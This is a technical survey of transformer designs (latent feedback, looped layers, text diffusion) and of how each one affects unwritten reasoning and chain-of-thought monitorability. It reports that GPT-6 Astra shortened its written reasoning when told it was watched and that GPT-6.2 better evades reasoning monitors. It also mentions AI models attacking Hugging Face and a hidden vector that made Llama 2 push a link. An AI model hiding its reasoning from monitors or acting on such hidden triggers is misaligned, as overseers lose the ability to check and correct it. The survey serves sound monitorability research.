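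If a program repeatedly replaces x with 0.5x + 3, x approaches 6 from any starting point, so the rule is stable. Starting from 10, for example, x goes to 8, 7 and 6.5. The rule 1.5x − 3 also leaves 6 unchanged, but it is unstable because x moves away from 6 when it starts anywhere else, as when it goes from 7 to 7.5 and then 8.25. Neither rule has 6 as a goal or measures how far x is from it.

When the full-bandwidth transformer processes the same text repeatedly, its hidden states stop changing much. This numerical stability doesn't show that the model is pursuing a target, and a stable loop can still carry a mistaken calculation.

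### The same depth with fewer readable steps

Wang and colleagues add two disclaimers about their design. The first is that, unlike older recurrent networks, it has no register that the model overwrites. The program does replace the single vector it feeds back, but by then that vector has shaped the keys and values at the next position, which stay in the cache.

Their second disclaimer is that feedback doesn't increase the asymptotic depth of generation, which is how the longest chain of operations grows with output length. Sheffield and colleagues name full-bandwidth transformers as an example of an especially large rise in opaque serial depth. Both statements are correct because asymptotic depth and opaque serial depth are different measures.

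Suppose a 24-layer model writes 1,000 tokens. An ordinary transformer feeds each token back into its first layer, so the longest chain of computation runs through 1,000 × 24 = 24,000 layers and passes through a readable token every 24 layers. Feeding back the hidden vector as well doesn't lengthen this chain, but the computation can then follow the vector through all 24,000 layers without passing through a token.

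The model still writes a token at every step, but this doesn't shorten the unreadable computation that runs through the hidden states. Sheffield and colleagues therefore calculate its length as the depth of one pass times the number of steps, as they do for Coconut. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes it harder to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought.

The 24,000 figure is an upper limit. Three-pass training directly teaches the model to use feedback over only two steps, and none of these tests measures how long a chain of hidden reasoning the model can sustain.

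### Feeding back more than the top layer

The top-layer state may not be the best one to feed back, because it mainly serves to predict the next token, which the model receives anyway. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) tested this by feeding back the state from one layer at a time. A layer somewhat below the top worked best, the seventh of eight in one model and the eighth of ten in another.

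Their own design, Attention Latent Feedback, draws on many layers. It treats the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer as separate sublayers, so a model with eight layers has 16. Each sublayer receives a blend of its usual input and the outputs of certain sublayers at the previous position. Leaving out a rescaling step, the input to sublayer l is

(1 − ρ_l) × usual input + ρ_l × Σ_(i ≥ l) β_i M_i v_i

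Here v_i is the output of sublayer i at the previous position, and M_i is a learned matrix that adapts it. The weights β_i sum to one and depend on the content, as in ordinary attention, but they range over depths instead of positions. The share ρ_l starts at 1% and changes during training.

Sublayer 5, for example, draws on the outputs of sublayers 5 to 16. It leaves out sublayers 1 to 4 because ordinary attention already makes their outputs available. The model also adds a transformed copy of the previous top-layer state to the token's embedding, so feedback enters at the input as well as at higher sublayers.

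Xiong and colleagues compared the designs in mixture-of-experts models with 1.6 to 4.0 billion weights, using two-pass training for the last quarter of each run. In the largest model, average accuracy on 17 benchmarks was 45.1% without feedback, 46.3% with the full-bandwidth design and 47.0% with their design, Attention Latent Feedback. It also had the lowest loss at all three sizes and added only about 1.1% to the computation per generated token.

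Much of the benefit came from the middle of the network. Keeping only the outputs of the most useful middle layer preserved 40% of the sublayer feedback's effect, compared with 21% for the top quarter of the layers. A fixed average of the four nearest sublayers, counting upwards from the one receiving the feedback, preserved 89% to 94% of the full design's reduction in loss.

The comparison also gives a less favourable estimate for the full-bandwidth transformer. At the smallest model size, it matched an ordinary transformer trained on 1.18 times as much data, whereas Wang and colleagues report 1.5 times. The extra passes increased training computation by about 25%, so feedback reduced the data needed but not the computation. Attention Latent Feedback matched 1.38 times the data with nearly the same computation. These figures come from developers comparing their own design with a rival, who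 tested the models on scoring given texts rather than writing long answers.

### When the model writes a text and when it reads one

In an ordinary transformer, the cache is the same whether the model samples "dog" or a person types it, but with latent feedback it can differ. If the model samples "dog" after "Fido is a", the input at that position combines the embedding of "dog" with the hidden state from "a". If the model later reads the same four words in one pass without feedback, the input at that position is only the embedding of "dog". The keys and values at "dog" then differ, and so do those at later positions that attend to it.

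The difference comes from how the program processes the word, not from who chose it. If a person types "dog" and the program runs it with feedback, the result is the same as if the model had sampled it. But developers may well have the program process prompts and prefilled text without feedback, because this takes only one pass. A prefilled word would then leave different entries in the cache from the same word written by the model, and a model could in principle learn to tell them apart.

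Reading a prompt with feedback can also affect a model's later predictions. Xiong and colleagues gave models the same 1,024-token prompt with and without feedback, then turned feedback on for the continuation in both cases. For the full-bandwidth design, the average loss on the continuation was 1.952 after reading the prompt with feedback and 1.962 after reading it without. The difference of 0.010 means that models that read the prompt without feedback gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. For Attention Latent Feedback, the difference was 0.003. The difference almost vanished in full-bandwidth models trained with random stretches without feedback, as Wang and colleagues recommend, though these models did worse when feedback was on throughout.

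The text alone is therefore no longer a complete state of the system. The record must also include which tokens the program processed with feedback and how many passes it made over the prompt. Together with the weights, this record determines every hidden state, apart from rounding.

To rebuild the cache exactly, a program has to process the prompt as before, then feed in the written tokens one at a time with feedback, doing the arithmetic in the original order. This takes as many sequential steps as writing the answer did. Saving the hidden states, which takes about 3 kilobytes per token for the main model in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, would let the program process all positions in parallel. But when the researchers tried this, rounding still made the keys and values differ from the originals by about 1%.

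A few parallel passes reproduce the original keys and values almost as closely without any saved states. Over four answers averaging 420 tokens, three passes gave keys and values within about 1.2% of the originals. The most probable next token was the same at 99.88% of positions and differed at about two positions in total.

Some methods for faster generation would make exact replay harder. In speculative decoding, a program guesses several tokens with little compute and has the model check them in parallel. With latent feedback, checking each guess requires the hidden state from the previous token, which the model is still computing. *Feedback Shortcut* (2026) therefore substitutes predicted states, so the resulting hidden states deviate from those of exact generation. A program that replays such an answer would also need a record of where the original run used predicted states, and would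 have to reproduce them.

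## Looped layers: recurrence before each token

A model with looped layers feeds a hidden state back to a lower layer at the same token position before producing a token there. Latent feedback, by contrast, carries the hidden state to the next position. Looping lets the model do more computation on each token without extra weights. Researchers call this recurrent depth, and they call a model built this way a looped transformer.

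### Eight layers of processing from four

Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times. A token's hidden state goes through the layers in this order:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The model therefore has a depth of eight with the weights of four layers. If a layers come before the loop, b layers are in it, c layers come after it and the loop runs r times, then

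depth = a + r × b + c

which here is 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 = 8.

In the earlier arithmetic example, an ordinary four-layer model had to double 2, add 3 and carry out four more instructions, but it had only reached 15 by its last layer. With the loop, layer 1 computes 4. Layers 2 and 3 compute 7 and 14 on the first pass and 15 and 30 on the second, and layer 2 computes the answer, 26, on the third. The model can continue past 15 without writing it. Layers 2 and 3 must be able to perform different operations, however, because their weights are the same on every pass and only the hidden state determines which operation comes next.

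### What the cache keeps from each pass

The loop repeats layers within each token position. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), hidden state passes between positions only through attention, as in an ordinary transformer. After the model samples a token, the program discards the hidden state from the loop, and the next position starts at layer 1 from the new token's embedding.

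The cache normally keeps separate entries for each pass. Layer 2 processes "Fido" three times, so it stores three keys and three values per head, and the whole model stores eight of each instead of four. At "is", the second pass through layer 2 attends to the second-pass entry for "Fido", and the third pass attends to the third-pass entry. The grid of layers and positions therefore has eight rows, some of which share weights, and information still moves only up and to the right. A result can go through at most eight layers before the model has to output a token.

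The text, the weights and the number of passes determine all these entries. Unlike in latent feedback, a program can also compute them in parallel by running the first pass at every position, then the second, then the third.

Looping saves weights but not cache memory. A program can save cache memory too by keeping only each token's latest entry for each looped layer, so that each pass overwrites the one before. The first pass at "is" then attends to the third-pass entries for "Fido", so results from late in one token's loop are available at the start of a later token's loop. Geiping and colleagues, who released the looped model Huginn in 2025, point out that sharing the cache between passes makes the computation deeper than the number of passes alone would.

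In the four-layer example, layer 2's third-pass entry for "Fido" contains the result of five layers of processing (1, 2, 3, 2, 3). The position of "is" can add four more layers before passing the result on in the same way, and so can every later position. For T tokens, the longest chain is 4T + 4 layers, which is 8 for one token and 404 for 100. This chain doesn't have to pass through the written words. A program rebuilding the cache from the text would have to process the tokens in order and overwrite the same entries, because a parallel run would give different numbers.

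### From Universal Transformers to two passes

In 2018, a year after the original transformer, Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly and can vary the number of passes by position. On each pass, the model computes a number between 0 and 1 for each position, and it stops updating a position when that position's running total gets close enough to 1. If the numbers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, it stops after the third pass. They reported that the model scored 0.9 points higher than an ordinary transformer on English-to-German translation, on a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations.

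Letting positions stop after different numbers of passes leaves gaps in the cache. If "Fido" stops after one pass and "is" continues to a third, "is" has no third-pass entry from "Fido" to attend to. The Universal Transformer copies the stopped position's last hidden state into the remaining passes. An engineer quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* calls variable looping unreliable and seldom worth the trouble, because it usually means giving up separate cache entries for each pass.

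Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights, has two layers before the loop, four in it and two after. In training it averaged 32 passes through the loop, for a depth of 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers, and it could run with up to 64 passes. The program can stop early when another pass barely changes the predicted probabilities. According to *Looped Transformers*, an online primer, such models improve with more passes during use.

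ByteDance's Ouro models, also from 2025, use up to four passes and learn how many to use. Their developers report that versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping, because the models also had different training data.

Larger looped models have used fewer passes. Loopie, released in July 2026 with 20 billion weights, uses two. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* calls it the largest looped model so far, in a literature survey that the post's author had an AI model write. The survey gives two reasons why long loops are unattractive:

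- **Instability:** Fu and colleagues (2026) found that plain looped models with 318 million weights got worse between three and six passes and collapsed at nine. A stabilized version could train with up to 12.
- **Diminishing returns:** Saunshi and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of depth. Going from 16 layers to 32 would then help only as much as going from 8 to 16, but take twice as many additional layers.

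*Loop as a Bridge* (2026) also found that hidden states degraded in the looped models it tested, but attributed this to current training methods rather than to looping itself.

Running a layer again usually helps a model less than adding a new one. Astral Codex Ten explains that a new layer has room for new knowledge, while a repeated layer only applies the same knowledge again. The survey's post quotes an estimate that running a block twice has the same effect as having 1.38 times as many weights, so a looped model with 7.25 trillion weights would perform like an ordinary one with 10 trillion.

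Looping also reduces how many tokens a model can write with a fixed amount of computation, because each token takes more. Astral Codex Ten adds that models learn to reason in writing partly from human text, which contains many examples of people thinking on paper. There is no similar supply of examples for reasoning in hidden states.

### What OpenAI has said about Astra

In early September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. The report compared the method to Huginn's and said that OpenAI was limiting it to keep the model's written reasoning legible, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*

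Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused. He said Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which neither confirms nor denies looping. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looped transformers, which would amount to an admission. But Pachocki's quoted words don't mention looped transformers. On December 5, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

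The depth figure comes from OpenAI, but it is hard to interpret, partly because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the company's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. For instance, if GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra's predecessor had 80, a 240-layer Astra would fit the statement but be three times as deep as its predecessor. Pachocki also didn't say whether the figure covers one token or a whole answer. That distinction could greatly change the unwritten depth if passes share cache entries, though it doesn't matter if each pass has its own.

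OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), reports that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In one test, telling the model that someone was monitoring its written reasoning made that reasoning shorter.

It is less clear whether looping contributed. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that "some architectural changes" improve what models can do without written reasoning, as does better prediction of ordinary text during pretraining. Its summary doesn't name the changes. The two statements are compatible, because monitoring could get harder without any new architecture, and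 a new architecture could make it harder still.

Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that looping explains Astra's shorter written reasoning, since a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, backtracks less and so needs fewer tokens. Raschka notes that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and that nobody took Sol's shorter reasoning as a sign of a less interpretable design.

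GPT-6.2 Astra continued both trends. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that it scores 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work while using 22% fewer output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, adds that in some tests the new model is better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. We can't infer from either result whether the model uses looped layers, since greater skill or different training could produce both.

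### Extra layers or a dial

The main defence of a short loop is that it does nothing that more layers wouldn't do. Astral Codex Ten points out that few people objected when the number of layers rose from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3. Sheffield and colleagues note that two passes through 60 layers can have about the same depth as one pass through 120. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the looped version might be slightly easier to monitor, because reusing the same weights restricts what the model can compute.

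This defence is sound for two models of equal depth, but a looped model's depth is easier to change. Doubling an ordinary model's depth means adding layers and training them, while a looped model may only need more passes. Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, therefore worries that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" for the number of passes, which OpenAI has set low for now. Huginn shows that such a dial is possible, since it could use 64 passes although it was rarely trained with that many. But Fu and colleagues found that performance became unpredictable beyond the number of passes used in training, so not every looped model has such a dial.

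Other critics worry more about precedent than about Astra itself. Several experts told Kahn that OpenAI's example could lead other companies to adopt looping and extend it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the AI industry's few red lines. Investigators had recently relied on written reasoning to work out what happened when OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

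The drop from 32 passes in Huginn to two in Loopie suggests little commercial reason for such a race at present. That could change if someone finds a cheap way to train longer loops.

Even doubling a model's depth may matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites research on the longest tasks models can complete without written reasoning, where a task's length is the time people need to do it. That length doubled with every 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers, so doubling the layers would multiply it by about six. The post cautions that the estimate is imprecise, and repeated layers probably add less than new ones. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, also quoted in the post, argues that limiting depth gives little protection unless the limit is very low, and that a limit in the hundreds is effectively no limit.

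Redwood Research proposes that companies disclose enough about their architectures for outsiders to judge how much unwritten reasoning those architectures allow, and that independent evaluators verify figures for opaque serial depth. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* reports that Pachocki promised at Astra's launch that OpenAI would hold back scaling if its ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level, which the quoted promise doesn't specify.

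### Rewriting a whole passage

Text diffusion models also loop before they fix any text, but they work on many positions at once. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model adapted from Gemma 4 26B A4B, writes in blocks of 256 tokens called canvases. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe how it fills one:

1. The program fills the canvas with random tokens.
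2. The network processes all positions together and computes probabilities for the token at each one. Positions on the canvas can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones.
3. The program samples a token at each position. It keeps those about which the model was fairly certain and replaces the others with random tokens.
4. The new canvas goes back through the network, and the program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens and the predictions stop changing.

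This usually takes 12 to 16 rounds, with a maximum of 48. At the end, the program takes the most probable token at each position.

The draft tokens aren't all that returns to the network. For each position, the program also computes a blend of token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

blend = Σ_j p_j e_j

If "dog" has a probability of 0.7 and "cat" 0.3, the blend is 0.7 times the embedding of "dog" plus 0.3 times that of "cat". A small network transforms the blend, and the program adds the result to the embedding of the draft token. The next round can therefore take "cat" into account even if the draft token is "dog".

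While the loop runs, the state includes these blends and the draft, which a reader of the finished text can't see. When the canvas is finished, the program adds only the canvas's final tokens to the prompt and starts the next canvas with random tokens and no blends. Two runs that reach the same final text through different drafts therefore have the same probabilities for what comes next.

How deep the unwritten computation goes depends on whether the drafts and blends count as readable. For a text of about 256,000 tokens, Engels and colleagues computed these upper bounds on opaque serial depth:

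| Model | Bound | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states not readable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The highest figure assumes all 48 rounds. With 16 rounds, it would be about a third as large, which is still nine to ten times Gemma 4's.

To find out whether the blends are readable, the researchers restricted the tokens in each one. The model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests didn't drop when they kept only tokens with a probability of at least 3%, or only the eight most probable tokens. They then examined the remaining tokens in responses to 800 user prompts. With the probability cutoff, most tokens matched or resembled a word that ended up at or near the same position. Many tokens in the top-eight lists were hard to interpret, because the model often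 had only one plausible candidate and the other seven were more or less arbitrary.

These results support the lower figure for DiffusionGemma, but they don't apply to looped transformers. A blend is made of token embeddings, which keeps it close to readable words, whereas an ordinary loop passes on the hidden state without converting it to anything like a token. Engels and colleagues warn that other diffusion models could become more opaque with different designs or more reinforcement learning.

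DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 in tests of how well a monitor could extract information from the model's written reasoning. But its drafts are harder to follow than ordinary written reasoning. Any word can change in any round and later words can influence earlier ones, so someone who reads every draft may still not know why one turned into the next.

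## Text, cache or latent vector: choosing the state in a control-theoretic description

To describe a generating model as a feedback system, a control engineer has to specify its state. For an ordinary transformer, either the text or the cache can serve as the state. Both choices give the same output probabilities, so the model's behaviour can't show which is the real state.

### One model, two sets of equations

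With the text as the state, a generation step is

draw w with probability p(w | text)

next text = text + w

Once the window is full, each new token also pushes out the oldest one. These equations have no terms for layers or hidden states. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that the same equations fit any model that writes one token at a time and has a limited window.

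Suppose a model has only two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible texts, so a table of 14 × 14 = 196 probabilities describes everything the model can do. Each text has only two possible successors (011 can become 110 or 111), so at most 28 of these probabilities are above zero. For GPT-3, the table would have about 10⁹⁶³² nonzero entries, too many to write down, but it would still describe the model's behaviour completely.

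Zekri and colleagues trained a small model of this kind on a sequence in which each digit is 1 if the previous three have an odd sum and 0 otherwise. Under greedy decoding, a model that had learned the rule perfectly would go from 011 to 110, 100, 001 and back to 011. Pakniyat predicts this kind of repetition for greedy decoding, and here a window must recur within eight steps because there are only eight full windows.

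With random sampling, the influence of the prompt fades instead. After about 300 steps at a temperature of 1, or 30 at a temperature of 2, the small model's probability of being in any given window no longer depended on where it had started. At a temperature of 0.2, it still did after a million steps. The guaranteed rate of fading is lower for longer windows, so we can infer little from this result about conversations of ordinary length.

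With the cache as the state, a step is

draw w with the probabilities given by the scores

next cache, next scores = F(cache, w)

The state has to include the scores here because the cache for "Fido is a" doesn't include the top layer's output at "a", which the model uses to choose the next word. Oomerjee and colleagues include the final hidden state for the same reason. Pakniyat treats each new token as an input, so the proof that the cache is a state can leave out the final hidden state.

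Given the same prompt, the two sets of equations assign the same probability to every continuation until the window is full. The text equations then drop the oldest token and move every other token up one position. To keep the probabilities the same, a program has to recompute the cache from the remaining tokens at their new positions, because merely deleting the oldest entries would be eviction.

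### Grouping texts by what they predict

Neither the text nor the cache has to be the smallest possible state. If two texts give the same probabilities for everything that could follow, a system that predicts the future doesn't need to tell them apart. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, therefore put two histories h and h′ in the same group if

P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future

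They call these groups causal states, but "causal" here is only about prediction, so "predictive states" is a clearer name.

The groups provably predict as well as the whole history does. Any other set of states that predicts equally well only divides the same groups more finely, apart from cases with zero probability. The current group and the next token also determine the next group, so a program could store the group and discard the text. These properties make predictive states the standard choice for a single definition of a process's state.

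*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that shows how to group texts into predictive states. A source repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit, and an observer starts reading without knowing where in the cycle it is. After reading 01, the observer knows that the random digit comes next. The same is true after 01101, so these two texts belong to the same predictive state.

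After 10, the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but here it's because the source could be about to produce either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The second digit after 10 is 1 with a probability of three quarters, while the second digit after 01 is always 0. The two texts therefore belong to different predictive states, even though they give the same probabilities for the next digit.

Merging only texts with identical predictions would probably merge very few texts in a real language model. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts practically always lead to different final hidden states, so their predictions will usually differ at least slightly. A much smaller state requires merging texts whose predictions are only nearly the same.

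Predictive states don't settle the choice between the text and the cache either, because both preserve every difference between histories that matters for prediction.

### Predictive states inside the network

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers compute something like these states. They trained small transformers on the output of artificial sources and compared the hidden states with the beliefs of an ideal observer. A belief here is a list of probabilities, one for each stage the source might be in. If b is the current belief and the next digit is x, then

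new belief = b T_x / (sum of the numbers in b T_x)

where T_x is a table of the probabilities that the source produces x in one stage and moves to another. In the example, the observer starts with (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for the three stages of the cycle. Reading a 1 changes this to (1/3, 0, 2/3), and reading a 0 after that changes it to (1/2, 1/2, 0).

One of their sources produces two random digits, followed by a 1 if the two differ and a 0 if they match. An ideal observer can have 36 different beliefs about this source, many of which give the same probabilities for the next digit, so a transformer that tracked only the next digit wouldn't need to distinguish them. The distances between the transformer's internal representations closely matched the distances between beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For distances between next-digit probabilities, R² was 0.31.

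The researchers could recover these beliefs from all the layers together, but not from the last layer alone. This makes sense, because the last layer only has to produce the next digit's probabilities. The lower layers' hidden states supply the keys and values that later positions use, so information about the more distant future is more useful there.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found similar representations in six open models that nobody had trained for the task. Each model read sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources. Probes recovered the ideal observer's belief from the hidden states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. These figures somewhat overstate the result, because probes also did surprisingly well on simplified sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before.

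The researchers then replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one, without changing the text. In the upper third of the network, this moved the model's predictions towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. But a belief also determines the probabilities for the next letter, so the edit may have worked only by changing those probabilities. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

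The match is weaker for text that looks more natural. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on documents with a hidden variable that could take one of eight states. The probe's R² was 0.49 at the best layer. The state to which it gave the highest probability was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. There is therefore good evidence that transformers approximate predictive states for simple sources, but much less evidence that they do so for ordinary language.

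### A loop that anyone can find

Predictive accuracy can't show that a model contains a particular feedback loop either. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, prove that two agents who respond to each other could have produced any paired sequence of symbols. The proof splits the sequence's probability into a chain of factors:

P(x₁) × P(y₁ | x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁, y₁) × P(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂) × …

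One agent can produce every x according to its factors, and the other can produce every y. This works even if a single person wrote both sides, as when a novelist writes dialogue. It also works for two unrelated series of coin tosses, where each agent ignores the other.

Ehrlich and colleagues had to look inside a model to find out what it represents. They trained a transformer on the exchanges of two simulated agents and found that separate parts of its hidden state represented beliefs about each agent. This saves space because, if each agent has three internal states and one agent chooses among three actions, tracking the agents separately takes 10 numbers instead of the 26 needed to track every combination.

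They then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between an edit with no effect on the predictions and a perfect one. Some other pairs of agents were harder to steer this way. The experiment shows that the model used separate beliefs about the agents, but not that the model itself consists of two agents.

### What inputs can make a model write

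Pakniyat describes generation as uncontrolled, because after the prompt nothing comes in from outside and the model draws every token from its own probabilities. Tool calls add outside input. If a model writes a request to read a thermometer, the program pauses generation, reads the thermometer, adds "19 °C" to the text and lets the model continue. Pakniyat treats the addition as a jump in the state that comes from the environment. With the cache as the state, the program applies F to each token of the reading without drawing any of them. The full transcript records the reading, which the prompt and the weights don't determine.

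Control theorists call an output reachable if some choice of inputs can produce it. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) studied reachability in three models with 7 to 40 billion weights. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction.

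The search found such a prompt at least 97% of the time for the token that actually came next in Wikipedia, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that the model already considered most likely. When targets were chosen evenly from the whole ranking, the search succeeded 46% of the time for Falcon 7B, and a prompt of four tokens or fewer was sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely. These are minimum figures, because a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists.

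Bhargava and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the outputs a prompt can reach in a single attention layer. The fixed text pushes the layer's output partly away from the target, and each prompt token can cancel only a limited amount of that push. If k tokens can't cancel all of it, no prompt of k tokens will reach the target.

Reaching one token is much easier than reaching a long passage. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts. There are 65,536 times as many 11-token passages, and under greedy decoding each prompt leads to only one. Most 11-token passages therefore can't be reached by any ten-token prompt.

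Pakniyat objects that this work treats the prompt as an input at one point and as a change to the starting text at another. Taking the cache as the state makes it clearer why this difference matters. Words added at the end leave the existing cache entries unchanged, while words added at the beginning change all the entries after them. The difference looks minor when the text is the state, since both add words to a string.

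### What a reader can work out

Observability concerns whether the state can be inferred from the outputs. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) ask when someone who sees only a model's output can work out what happened inside it.

Suppose the model with a three-digit window starts from an unknown prompt and writes 0, 1, 1. These digits fill the window, so the reader knows all the text the model is using. A reader who also has the weights can compute every hidden state from that text. Liu and colleagues prove this for windows of any length. If the reader also knows the prompt, they can compute the hidden states before the window fills.

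The guarantee fails if the program feeds back a vector instead of a token. Liu and colleagues prove that some models of this kind have internal states that no reader could recover from the output, but they don't prove this for all such models. With Coconut, for instance, a reader who knows the prompt, the weights and the number of thoughts can recompute every thought. For a state to be unrecoverable, the reader must lack some other information, such as part of the prompt or the result of a random draw.

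The text a user sees may not reveal which hidden prompt the model received. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B a one-token system prompt, chosen from 100 possibilities, followed by a sentence the user could see. They compared up to 100 tokens of greedy output. The largest group of system prompts that produced identical text contained about 35% of the prompts in GPT-2 and about 20% in Llama 2. Replacing the user's sentence with an input optimized to expose the differences reduced the largest group in GPT-2 to 1%.

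Two runs with identical text so far can continue differently. The researchers trained a hidden vector for Llama 2 and asked the model whether large language models are dangerous. The answer began with the same sentence as the model's normal answer but continued with an instruction to visit a link. The visible text wasn't a state for this user, because it didn't determine the probabilities of what came next. The full record, including the hidden vector, was still a state for the company running the model. Part of a model's state can therefore be invisible to its users even if the architecture is an ordinary transformer.

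### Six designs compared

The table compares the designs discussed so far. "Full text" means every token the model has processed, including hidden prompts, tool results and filler. The table assumes the reader also has the weights, and ignores rounding.

| Design | What passes between steps | Does the full text restore it? | Where chance enters | Do results return to the lowest layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
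| Standard | Sampled token and cache | Yes | Drawing the token | Only through the token |
| Evicting | Sampled token and surviving cache entries | Yes, if the program repeats the same evictions | Drawing the token | Only through the token |
| Filler-using | Filler token and cache | Yes | Nowhere during supplied filler, then in drawing the answer | Not through fixed filler, only through informative tokens |
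| Continuous thought | Top-layer vector and cache | Yes, with the number of thoughts, unless the program samples the thoughts | Drawing the answer, and in some versions the thoughts | Yes, through the vector |
| Latent feedback | Sampled token, top-layer vector and cache | Yes, with a record of where and how the program used feedback | Drawing the token | Yes, through the token and the vector |
| Looped | Sampled token and cache | Yes, with the number of passes and the rule for storing entries | Drawing the token | Only through the token, though the loop returns them to its own first layer |

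Whether the state can be recomputed from the text doesn't depend on whether results return to the lowest layer. Latent feedback returns a whole vector to that layer, and Xiong and colleagues point out that this vector preserves more about the model's predictions than the sampled token does. If the model sampled "dog", the vector can still reflect how likely "cat" was. But a program can recompute that probability from the earlier text and the weights.

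### Changing the cache while the text stays the same

Experimenters have to make the text and the cache inconsistent to find out which one the next step depends on, because the two always match in an ordinary run.

When Lorup and Brauer and colleagues transplanted cached vectors without changing the text, the output often followed the cache. Changing the text without updating the cache would have no effect at first, because the text affects the next step only through the cache and the newest token. For example, if a program changed "red" to "blue" in its stored text but kept the old cache, the model would continue as if the text still said "red".

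The other test is to delete the cache and recompute it from the text. In an unaltered run of an ordinary transformer, this makes no difference apart from rounding. After a transplant, it shows whether the transplanted information has reached the text. Suppose the text says that a door is red, and an experimenter transplants cache entries from a text in which the door is blue. If the cache is recomputed immediately, the information that the door is blue is lost. If the model has already written "the blue door", the recomputed cache still contains that information, because it is now in the text.

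Together, the tests distinguish the cache, which directly affects the next step, from the text, which is a record from which a program can restore the cache. Prediction alone can't make this distinction. Editing the stored words to correct a model while it is writing works only if the program then recomputes the cache from the edited point onwards. In a model with latent feedback, the program also has to recompute the vector it feeds back, or the old words could still affect the next step.

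Transplanting cache entries can also mislead, because the model may be responding only to the disruption. The evidence is stronger when the output moves towards the answer that the new entries imply, as Brauer and colleagues found.

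## Whether the loop corrects errors

Transplants can show which channel the next token depends on, but not whether anything in the system works towards a target, because a channel can carry a mistake as accurately as a correct result. A model generating text has a goal in the cybernetic sense only if its loop includes feedback that corrects errors.

### A target, a measurement and a correction

In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces this idea of purpose to the Second World War, when Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device that could predict an enemy aircraft's position. In the paper that followed, Rosenblueth and colleagues contrasted a target-seeking torpedo with a clock. People design clocks for a purpose, and clocks run in an orderly way, but they don't move towards any particular final condition.

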